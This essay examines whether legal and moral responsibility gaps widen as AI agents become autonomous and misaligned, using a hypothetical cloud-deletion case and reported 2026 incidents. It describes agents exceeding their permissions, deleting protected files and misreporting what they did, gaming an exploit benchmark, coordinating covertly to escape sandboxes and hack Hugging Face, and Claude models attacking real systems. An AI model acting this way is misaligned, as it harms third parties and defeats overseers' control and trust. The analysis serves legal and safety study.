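# Whether responsibility gaps widen as AI agents become more autonomous and possibly misaligned

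## Responsibility gaps, AI agents and misalignment: what the words mean

A responsibility gap exists when nobody can fairly or legally be held responsible for a harm caused through an AI system. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for two decades over whether learning machines create such gaps. The argument matters more now that companies let AI systems work unattended for hours and some of those systems have done things their makers did not want.

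In a hypothetical case, a furniture retailer rents storage and computing power from a cloud provider, and its bill has been growing. A manager gives an AI agent, which a software company trained and sells, access to the retailer's cloud account and tells it only to cut the monthly bill by a fifth. Overnight, the agent deletes a large store of files that nobody has opened for months, along with the backups, and the bill falls. The files were product drawings that a small supplier kept in a shared part of the retailer's account. Redrawing them will cost the supplier $100,000.

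The manager, the retailer and the software company each have some defence against being held responsible for the deletion. The manager never mentioned the drawings and did not know they were there. The retailer bought a product that its seller advertised for exactly this job. The software company had never heard of the supplier. The agent deleted the drawings, but it has no money and no legal standing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that American tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful injury) does not count an AI system as a legal person, so responsibility has to fall on a human being or a company. The retailer is the obvious candidate, since it gave the agent the power to delete. A responsibility gap opens only if all three defences succeed.

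### Paying and blaming

The supplier wants its $100,000, and it may also want to hear that somebody did wrong. It could get either one without the other. A liability gap exists when the injured party has no claim against anyone able to pay. A culpability gap exists when nobody had the knowledge or intent that moral blame or a criminal conviction requires.

Suppose a statute makes every company that runs an agent pay for whatever the agent destroys, however careful the company was. The supplier gets its money and the liability gap closes. It may remain true that nobody at the retailer or the software company did anything worth condemning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, press this point against reformers who would deal with the whole problem through no-fault compensation. Settling who pays, they argue, leaves open who was responsible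 and how to prevent the next loss, and a rich company may find the payments easy to bear. (Their other three gaps concern people's ability to explain their decisions to one another, public bodies' ability to explain theirs to citizens, and the willingness of engineers and managers to prevent harm in the first place.)

The reverse happens too. If the software company knew that its agent tended to wipe backups, sold it anyway and then went bankrupt, it is clearly to blame but can't pay for the damage.

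### Control and knowledge

To decide whether a person is to blame, philosophers usually ask whether she had control over what happened and whether she knew what she was doing. According to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), a person is responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among alternatives in light of those facts.

*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes a demanding version of this test from a lenient one. The demanding version applies to intention and culpability, where control means a free and voluntary choice and knowledge means actual awareness of the facts. The lenient version applies to risk and negligence, where control means only having caused the damage and knowledge means understanding and avoiding reasonably foreseeable consequences. The manager is not culpable under the demanding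 version, because she had no idea the drawings existed. She may be negligent under the lenient version, because anyone who lets software delete files overnight should foresee that it might delete someone else's. A culpability gap therefore opens more easily than a liability gap, and showing that the first exists does not show that the second does.

Matthias claimed that neither condition is met when machines learn. Ordinarily the operator is responsible for a machine that works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. But when a machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour depends partly on what it encounters after delivery, so neither party can predict or control it well enough to deserve the blame. One of Matthias's examples is an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Matthias concluded that society must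 either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or face an "ever-widening responsibility gap". Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the claim seem stronger than it is when applied to compensation, since the law can make people pay for things they could not control.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the claim to AI agents, arguing that it is hard to blame any one individual because users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over an agent's behaviour. This is a weaker conclusion than Matthias's. Several people may be to blame even when it is hard to single one out, and employers and dog owners also lack complete control over their employees and dogs.

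### Agents and degrees of autonomy

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals, using the tools at its disposal. A system that logs in and deletes data to save on storage fits this definition, while a chatbot that only lists ways to save does not.

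Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that what is new about AI agents is that a person sets the end while the agent chooses the means. In their example, a person decides what the research is for, while a research agent chooses the sources, weighs them against each other and structures the report. In the cloud case, the manager chose the end, a lower bill. The agent chose deletion over, say, moving old files to cheaper storage, and the harm came entirely from that choice.

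Autonomy is a matter of degree. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) distinguishes semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, from fully autonomous ones, which can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. Most cases fall between the two, and they differ in at least three ways.

- Task length. In July 2026 the UN panel cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, the panel expects, agents will before long finish jobs that keep a human programmer busy for days or weeks.
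- Breadth of permissions. With access only to read the billing records, the retailer's agent could have recommended the deletion but could not have carried it out.
- Frequency of human approval. Had the agent needed a yes before each deletion, some person would have given it, and the supplier would know whom to ask. (Someone who approves four hundred deletions in an evening probably reads very few of them.)

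How long an agent works and what it has permission to do vary independently. An agent that works for a week with narrow permissions may be less dangerous than one that works for five minutes with the master password.

### Misalignment and its neighbours

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. The UN panel's September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, similarly describes capable agents pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions. Neither definition requires the system to be malicious or conscious.

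The supplier could lose its drawings in other ways. It would be a malfunction if a software fault sent a correct delete command to the neighbouring folder. It would be misuse if the manager had fallen out with the supplier and told the agent to wipe the drawings, and the bad aim would be the manager's. The agent might also check who owns the files, find that somebody at the retailer mislabelled them years ago as the retailer's own discarded drafts, and delete them. That would be an accident in carrying out the intended goal, because the agent had the right aim and used a method the developer intended, but the result was bad.

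In a case of misalignment, the label instead reads "supplier's property, do not delete", and the agent edits the label, deletes the files and reports that it removed only duplicates. All four cases leave an empty folder, so an outside observer can distinguish them only from the agent's logs. Many real cases will be less clear. For example, an agent whose training rewarded lower bills and little else might ignore the label without altering it. Whether its developer "intended" that depends on how much one infers from the choice of reward.

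A misaligned goal does no damage by itself. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the press release for the brief, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that together could cause people to lose control of an AI system: its goal is misaligned, it can act on that goal, and nothing in its environment stops it. In the retailer's case, the environment was a shared account that people had set up without locking the supplier's part of it.

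Some critics distrust the word "misalignment" altogether. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the system had not failed at all. They argue that agents will take harmful shortcuts if they are given a fixed goal, denied legitimate routes to it and held to only weak rules, and that calling the outcome misalignment shifts culpability from the companies to the model. This is a fair warning about how people use the word, but a less convincing reason to drop it. Whether an agent's conduct matched its developer's intentions is a separate question from whether the developer took reasonable care, and a developer can fail on both counts. The UN panel's press release itself gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as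 the default reading of the incident.

### The legal vocabulary

The developer is the organisation that trains the model, the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, and the user is the person who gives it instructions. Here they are the software company, the retailer and the manager. One company can be both developer and deployer, or two firms can split the roles, as when Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. Two such firms can divide the risk between themselves by contract, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, but the supplier is not a party to that contract.

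These roles rest on an old legal division. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes how most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. AI systems have so far been treated as objects. When an object causes harm, the law normally traces the harm to a subject, for instance through product liability for manufactured goods or the liability of animals' owners. Failing that, it treats the event as an "act of god" and the loss stays with whoever suffered it, so liability gaps existed long before computers.

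Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. An American claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was a factual cause of the injury, that the connection between the two was close enough for the law to recognise, and that there was damage. Under the usual "but-for" test, conduct is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The problem with this test is that many people's conduct can meet it. The drawings would still exist if the manager had not granted access, and they would also exist if the supplier had kept a copy elsewhere.

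Scope of liability, which American lawyers often call "proximate cause", narrows the set of people who can be held liable. The main question is foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred. Lost files are a foreseeable result of careless deletion. If the agent had instead broken into the supplier's own computers and cancelled its invoices to save the retailer money, the retailer could argue more strongly that it was not liable for that kind of harm.

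Under strict liability, the claimant must prove causation and loss but not a lack of care, so the defendant pays even if it did everything a reasonable company would do. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would apply the American rule of strict liability for ultrahazardous activities to advanced AI. For many agent cases, *Acting with AI* (2026) prefers an inquiry into how the person and the system shared the planning, but it concedes that strict liability serves victims better when evidence of that interaction is genuinely unavailable. This concession matters a great deal to a supplier whose claim depends on somebody else's logs.

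### What "widen" could mean

The claim that responsibility gaps widen as agents become more autonomous could mean that the number of harms for which nobody answers goes up. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how this might happen when an agent's maker is impossible to identify or is a loose software collective with no central structure. If such an agent deletes the drawings, the supplier has nobody to sue. But the number can also go up just because agents do more. If they do ten times as much work and cause ten times as many losses, there will be ten times as many unanswered harms, even though the law holds someone responsible for the same share of harms as before.

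A gap could also widen in the sense that each victim recovers less. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss in which the victim is 1% at fault, a wealthy defendant 1% and a much poorer defendant 98%. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything due from any defendant at fault, so the wealthy one can end up paying $99,000. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share, so the wealthy one owes $1,000. If the poorer one has nothing, the victim gets only that $1,000.

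Blaming the machine can have a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to divide fault in written scenarios, including one about lost data, and 36% assigned some to the AI system. The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and had them divide it again. They shifted some of the AI's blame to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. A real jury might behave differently from online survey participants. But blame shifted to the victim reduces the award, and in a few American states any fault by the victim can eliminate it.

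Or victims might still be compensated while the grounds for blame weaken, because fewer people involved knew or controlled enough to deserve it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on a good excuse will take less care. They also argue that bureaucracies and corporations produced culpability gaps well before machine learning, so the fair comparison for the retailer's agent is a large contracting firm doing the same job, with layers of people who each knew a little. A law that required deployers to carry insurance and pay for harm regardless of fault could leave fewer victims uncompensated and increase what each one recovers. It would not strengthen the grounds for blame, and on Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's view it might make that problem worse by drawing attention away from it.

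## The argument that autonomy widens the gap, premise by premise

The case for expecting wider gaps comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. A person or company answers for a harm only if it had some control over the cause and could have foreseen the harm.
2. Longer tasks and wider permissions leave people with less control over an agent and less foresight about what it will do.
3. Misalignment makes this worse, because a misaligned agent acts against its developer's wishes.
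4. The agent itself cannot answer for anything.
5. So more harms go unanswered as agents become more autonomous and more of them turn out to be misaligned.

Most of this is Matthias's argument about learning machines, with misalignment added. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not automatically follow. Control and foresight come in degrees, so a person who loses some of either stops being responsible only if they fall below the minimum that law or morality sets. Nobody is responsible for a harm only if everyone involved falls below that minimum. In the cloud case, the supplier can still hold someone responsible if just one of the manager, the retailer and the software company meets it.

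### Blame, payment and foresight

The claim that nobody is responsible without control and foresight is roughly right about blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, give three conditions for blaming someone who failed in an obligation. She must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. She must have committed the act or caused the result. And she must have known it was wrong, or be someone who should have known, so careless people can be blamed as well as malicious ones. Serious crimes usually require actual knowledge or intent, so the premise is strongest in criminal law.

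The argument is much weaker as a claim about who must pay. In common-law countries, the keeper of a tiger may have to pay for a mauling however good the cage was, because liability for wild animals can be strict. An article in Solicitors Journal describes commentators who compare highly autonomous agents to wild animals and predictable tools to pets, whose owners typically pay only if they were at fault or knew the animal was dangerous. Under vicarious liability, an employer likewise pays for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if no manager was at fault.

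Whether a victim can use these rules against the owner of an AI agent depends on the country. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding legal statement on AI and English law, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* deals only with harms that nobody set out to cause. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a summary by Whittaker, who advised the drafters, explains that an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. It adds that strict product liability, under a 1987 statute, covers AI inside a physical product such as a robot but probably not AI that is purely software.

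In England, a stranger harmed by a software agent usually has to prove that somebody was careless, which depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. Premise 1 describes that claimant's position quite well, but only because of how Parliament worded a statute before the web existed. The Law Commission intends to review that statute, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that treat software as a product. Legislators could make the premise false for most compensation claims without changing the agents.

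If it were unjust to make blameless people pay for damage, that might be a reason to hesitate before requiring it. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, notes that blaming a person who is not responsible is unjust almost by definition. The claim that it is unjust to make her pay for damage she caused is separate and more contentious, and it needs an argument.

### Handing over control

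A long task with wide permissions does leave people with less control over any single action and less ability to foresee it. Mukherjee and Chang call the conduct of such agents "fluid" because it is partly random, changes as the user interacts with the agent, and adapts to new settings. They argue that, in practice, nobody can reliably separate what the person contributed from what the machine did. Because tort claims depend on tracing harm to somebody's conduct, Mukherjee and Chang would replace that inquiry with strict liability for enterprises or no-fault schemes for particular sectors.

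In an example from *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it designs and sends out a team of ScraperBots that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was too general to count as an act of copying. She did not know about the bots and could not supervise them, so the usual ways of making one person liable for another's copying fail too. The developer can reply that its product has many lawful uses. The agent's autonomy "becomes a shield" against liability for both the user and the developer.

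The example shows less than it seems to about cases like the deleted drawings, because its defences come from American copyright law, where liability depends largely on who copied, who knew and who could supervise. In negligence, the supplier has to show that a careful manager would not have let an agent run unattended overnight on a shared account with permission to delete the backups. It does not have to show that the manager knew what the agent would do.

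Mukherjee and Chang do not think the gap is permanent either. They propose that courts treat features of the agent as evidence about the people behind it. The way the agent pursues goals would serve as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. A graph of the links between people and systems would then help a court divide culpability among developers, deployers and users. In the cloud case, a court might ask whether the agent had predicted that somebody would miss the files and whether anyone had built in a check before deletion, though the supplier would still need the logs.

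Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that lawyers exaggerate how new AI's legal problems are, and that AI mostly resembles traditional products. Herbosch calls the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive "technological exceptionalism." Uncertain causation, for example, is a familiar problem in medical malpractice, where a patient who received bad treatment may be unable to show that good treatment would have cured her. Courts found ways to deal with that, and Herbosch would extend them to AI. Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, but accepts that highly complex or opaque systems call for targeted changes to the law. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is warier of change and argues that general rules on harm, fraud and contract rarely need to be supplemented by new statutes, partly because legislators are bad at predicting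 technology and large companies often succeed in shaping the rules.

The UK drafters are closer to Herbosch's view. According to Whittaker, they see no particular difficulty in applying the but-for test to AI in general. Where the test is too demanding, English courts can sometimes ask instead whether the defendant materially contributed to the damage or materially increased the risk of it. But the drafters also count opaque decisions by highly autonomous systems among the hardest open problems, and Mukherjee and Chang's worry is most persuasive for those decisions. Herbosch's article also covers only existing and foreseeable "weak" AI, which performs specific, targeted tasks, and the general-purpose agents that companies sell in 2026 do not fit that description easily.

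A simpler reply to premise 2 is that people control the decision to give up control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the case of a drunk driver, who cannot steer properly at the moment of the crash but could have decided earlier not to get into the car. They call this indirect blame, and it can fall on someone other than the person or thing that did the damage. Someone who sabotages your brakes, for example, may be to blame for your accident. For autonomous machines, they look for blame among the people they call "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators.

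Königs describes a similar case. An engineer builds a highly autonomous vehicle and sends it out, knowing she cannot control it or predict precisely what it will do. She makes no effort to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. The vehicle's unpredictability would be a strange excuse, since it was a reason to take more care.

Longer tasks can make harm easier to foresee, in the sense that matters for negligence. Suppose each action an agent takes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging someone's property, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful action is about 0.5% in a task of five actions and about 86% (1 − 0.999^2000) in a task of 2,000. The manager of the longer task has much more reason to expect some harm, even though they are less able to predict which action will cause it.

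None of this refutes the premise. If we trace blame to an earlier choice, we still have to ask what could have been foreseen then, and sometimes that choice was made carefully. The retailer might have tested the agent for months, limited its permissions and kept separate backups, and still have suffered a failure that no test revealed. People may also become less free to choose whether to delegate. Whittaker reports that under English law a doctor or lawyer could be negligent for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

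In legal terms, the premise depends on what counts as reasonable care when nobody can predict an agent's individual actions, and on how much control developers keep. A company that runs an agent on its own servers may be able to monitor it and shut it down after release, and a duty to do so would restore some of the control lost to autonomy.

### When the agent acts against its developer's wishes

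A developer whose agent rewrites labels and deletes a supplier's property can truthfully say that it didn't want this to happen. That matters if the charge is intentional wrongdoing, but much less in negligence, which exists largely to deal with harms the defendant did not want. Premise 3 supports the conclusion only if it means that misaligned conduct is harder to foresee than an ordinary malfunction, or that it somehow breaks the link between the developer and the result.

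Misaligned conduct is arguably easier to foresee than a random fault. A disk fault could destroy any file in the account, but an agent trying to cut a storage bill will target large files that nobody opens, and then whatever prevents it from deleting them. Someone who knows the agent's goal and permissions could make a reasonable list of likely harms in advance. Tucker and colleagues rely on the same point when they object to the word "misalignment", since they regard an agent's harmful shortcuts as predictable.

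*AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a commentary on English law by the law firm Pinsent Masons, opens by saying that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that autonomy widens the gap. The passage it quotes from the UK statement is more cautious. It is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", and much depends on the system's capabilities, its level of autonomy and the human supervision it had or should have had. The word "kind" still helps claimants, because a supplier could be liable even if nobody foresaw the editing of one particular label, provided it was foreseeable that agents would get round a restriction to finish a job.

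However, a purposeful failure can be harder to detect. A random fault should turn up in realistic testing about as often as it does in use. An agent that can distinguish a test from real work might behave well in the test, and an agent that falsely reports deleting only duplicates has hidden the evidence of its last failure. A developer could then know that agents sometimes cheat but be unable to tell whether or when this one does. That general knowledge would count against the developer in negligence. Under strict product liability, the developer might plead the development risks defence, arguing that no available test could have revealed the defect.

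Claimants also face a harder task when an agent has a wide range of abilities. Whittaker reports that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable, whereas the developer of a foundation model (a large model that other companies adapt for many purposes) is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A company that sells an agent for managing cloud storage can hardly claim that lost files were unforeseeable. A company whose model runs cloud accounts, chemistry software and payroll for thousands of customers can more plausibly say that it did not foresee a particular harm, even though greater autonomy makes it more foreseeable that some harm will occur.

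Developers might also argue that courts should treat a misaligned agent's choice like a bad actor's. The choice could then be a superseding cause, and the developer might escape liability. The UK drafters think developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses their AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse but didn't. But the drafters seem to treat an AI system acting autonomously differently, with liability as the usual result. This seems right to me only to the extent that the harm was foreseeable, and courts have yet to work out the hard cases.

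### The agent as defendant

Nobody can sue an AI agent, and Mukherjee and Chang point to statutes in Idaho and Utah that expressly deny AI legal personhood. But people injured by cars and dogs regularly recover money, even though nobody can sue a car or a dog.

Mukherjee and Chang also discuss an older comparison, from Roman law. Enslaved people had no legal personhood, but they traded on their masters' behalf with funds the masters had assigned to them. A creditor could sue the master for the whole debt if the master had ordered the deal, but only up to the value of the fund if the deal concerned managing it. The master's liability depended on how much authority he had given. A modern court could similarly make a deployer's liability depend on the permissions it gave its AI agent.

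Premise 4 has a larger effect through vicarious liability. Suppose an employee of the retailer had carelessly deleted the drawings during a night shift. The supplier could claim from the retailer by proving the employee's carelessness, without having to fault anyone in management. If an agent replaces the employee, this route disappears on the UK drafters' view, because there is no longer a person whose wrong the retailer must answer for. The supplier now has to show that the manager who set up the agent, or someone else at the retailer or the software company, was careless. Each such replacement makes a stranger's claim somewhat harder to prove, even if the agent makes no more mistakes than the employee did.

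Courts could reduce the difference by expecting a high standard of care from companies that use agents. English law also has some duties that an organisation cannot delegate. In Whittaker's example, an NHS trust that owes such a duty to its patients cannot escape liability by blaming an outside developer for a faulty AI tool. But a retailer does not obviously owe such a duty to a supplier. And when agents pass work to other agents, it gets harder even to identify the human decision that a claimant should challenge.

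People may also misjudge how much blame a machine's conduct calls for. Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, observed that a human being who did what such a weapon might do would immediately face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that this is the wrong comparison. A machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and nobody thinks that something has gone missing when a toddler breaks a vase and escapes blame. (Most people would want to know where the parents were.)

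### How much of the conclusion survives

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is any gap to widen. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents his reasoning as a dilemma. If responsibility for the harm traces back to people, they are responsible. If it does not, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then it is a mistake to demand a culprit. Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that some kinds of responsibility might be appropriate for some machines.

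*Find the Gap*, a philosophical paper on AI and responsibility, adds that people routinely act without full knowledge or full control. If that were enough to abolish responsibility, it would make little sense to hold human beings responsible. The paper criticizes Tigard for not properly explaining what justifies holding people responsible, and argues that the practice is justified because it helps make people more responsible agents. On that view, there could be good reason to hold a developer responsible for an AI agent it only partly controlled, because doing so would teach developers to behave better.

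Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reach a conclusion like Tigard's with a more formal argument. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human being for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So whenever blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone, and the definition is contradictory.

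Having a reason to do something may not imply being able to do it. A bankrupt debtor, for example, seems to have a reason to repay her debt even though she doesn't have the money. The contradiction also depends on the assumption that the machine itself can't be blamed, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks adopt as a working hypothesis.

A bigger limitation is that these arguments concern blame, and the supplier is short $100,000 whether or not blame is fitting. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, accept that some harms these machines cause are blameless. A blameless accident can still leave a liability gap.

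Königs does not rule out responsibility gaps but asks exactly when they occur. He defines a gap as a case in which nobody is responsible for what a system did because the system is autonomous. Carelessness or malice cannot plausibly create such a gap, as the case of the negligent engineer shows. A gap would require conduct that is blameworthy when an ordinary machine does the damage but blameless when an autonomous one does, and Königs thinks nobody has adequately described such conduct.

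The retailer that tested its agent for months is blameless because of the care it took. It would be blameless for the same reason if it had tested an ordinary machine just as thoroughly and missed a fault that no test could reveal, so the agent's autonomy creates no new excuse. Autonomy may still produce more accidents of this sort, and the number of harms that no one answers for could then rise.

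How far it rises depends partly on how much care people have to take. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with that of a control gap. An agent has a control gap if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate, and it therefore exposes others to unacceptable risk. They argue that designers, builders and regulators of artificial agents have a duty to close such gaps, for example by making the agents safer or by keeping meaningful human control over them. They also think that the acceptable level of risk may be lower for a machine than for a human. If courts adopted a standard like that, they would find many developers careless who now look careful, and fewer harms would count as blameless accidents.

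Königs also doubts that the remaining gaps would do much harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people with a ready excuse will take less care. Königs replies that careless people have no such excuse, so it remains fair to blame them, make them pay and punish them, which preserves the incentive to take care. The reply is sound as a point about justice. In practice, though, deterrence depends on what a claimant can prove, so a careless developer that holds the only logs may have little to fear.

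Königs deliberately leaves out the "problem of many hands", in which many people each contribute a little to a harm. The engineer in his example designs, builds, programs and operates the vehicle alone. The supplier, by contrast, may face a manager, a retailer, a software company and the developer of the underlying model, each of whom was only slightly careless.

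## The 2026 containment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that its AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. These were containment failures, in which agents reach systems outside the environment where their developer meant them to stay. Both companies were testing how well their models could hack, and had left off some of their usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

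### How OpenAI's agents got to Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store that they all shared.

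Agents had started misusing the store two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and by 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report of 26 August that its staff saw parts of this at the time.

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
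- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out the store. The next day OpenAI discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and began closing the holes. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

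OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage and had to decide whether to restart the tests did not know about the message board, though the company's own responders had found it a week earlier.

By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They exploited flaws in the company's systems and used login details that some of its users had left exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its servers,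 downloaded four private code repositories and took a limited amount of other private data. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It stopped the activity and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but according to the programmer Willison, it did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about odd behaviour inside OpenAI's network led to the investigation that connected the two events. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion had ended.

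### What OpenAI disclosed

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models so "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym that they had gone to Hugging Face to steal the answers. The August reports give a different explanation. According to METR, within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce a valid flag for any task. But they had read a paper on ExploitGym that describes a second check, on whether an agent got its flag through the intended weakness, and they expected to fail it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

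OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published alongside the technical report, describes what made the incident likely. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. One of the training runs that contributed to the model had also rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating.

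OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It now requires this monitoring when testing models this capable that can use tools. OpenAI also found afterwards that adding the instructions and surrounding software from its public product could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

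Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to review only events from 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal starting date but says that nearly all the transcripts it read came from 7 July or later. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. It did not examine the training incidents in May or OpenAI's own investigation.

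There is independent evidence of what the agents did, but the account of what staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI. A negligence claim would depend heavily on that knowledge. The admission about 27 June is probably reliable because it goes against OpenAI's interests, but a claimant would want to see the internal messages.

### Anthropic's cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents. In all three, the prompt stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, the models did have internet access and did not have to break out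 of anything to use it.

Claude Opus 4.7 was told to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

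An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It eventually worked out that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic reached two of the three victims before it published, and neither had noticed the break-in. Those two companies could hardly have claimed compensation if Anthropic had kept quiet, however clear the law was. Agents that break in quietly may create more of these practical liability gaps, because victims can't seek compensation for harm they never learn about.

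In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. The models had done what the test asked but were mistaken about where they were. In September, Anthropic largely withdrew that judgement. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

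The main evidence came from rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the original transcript and changing what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system. The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring than it did in July, because the model kept attacking in most reruns. Opus 4.7 did better in one respect, attacking much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

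Anthropic's July search had also missed an older case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from quitting. It then reached the internet, took over the third party's system and read one person's private information. The model never described the setting as a simulation in its reasoning, and it mostly treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise. It stopped only when it ran out of computing budget. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

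### Known limits and mistaken beliefs

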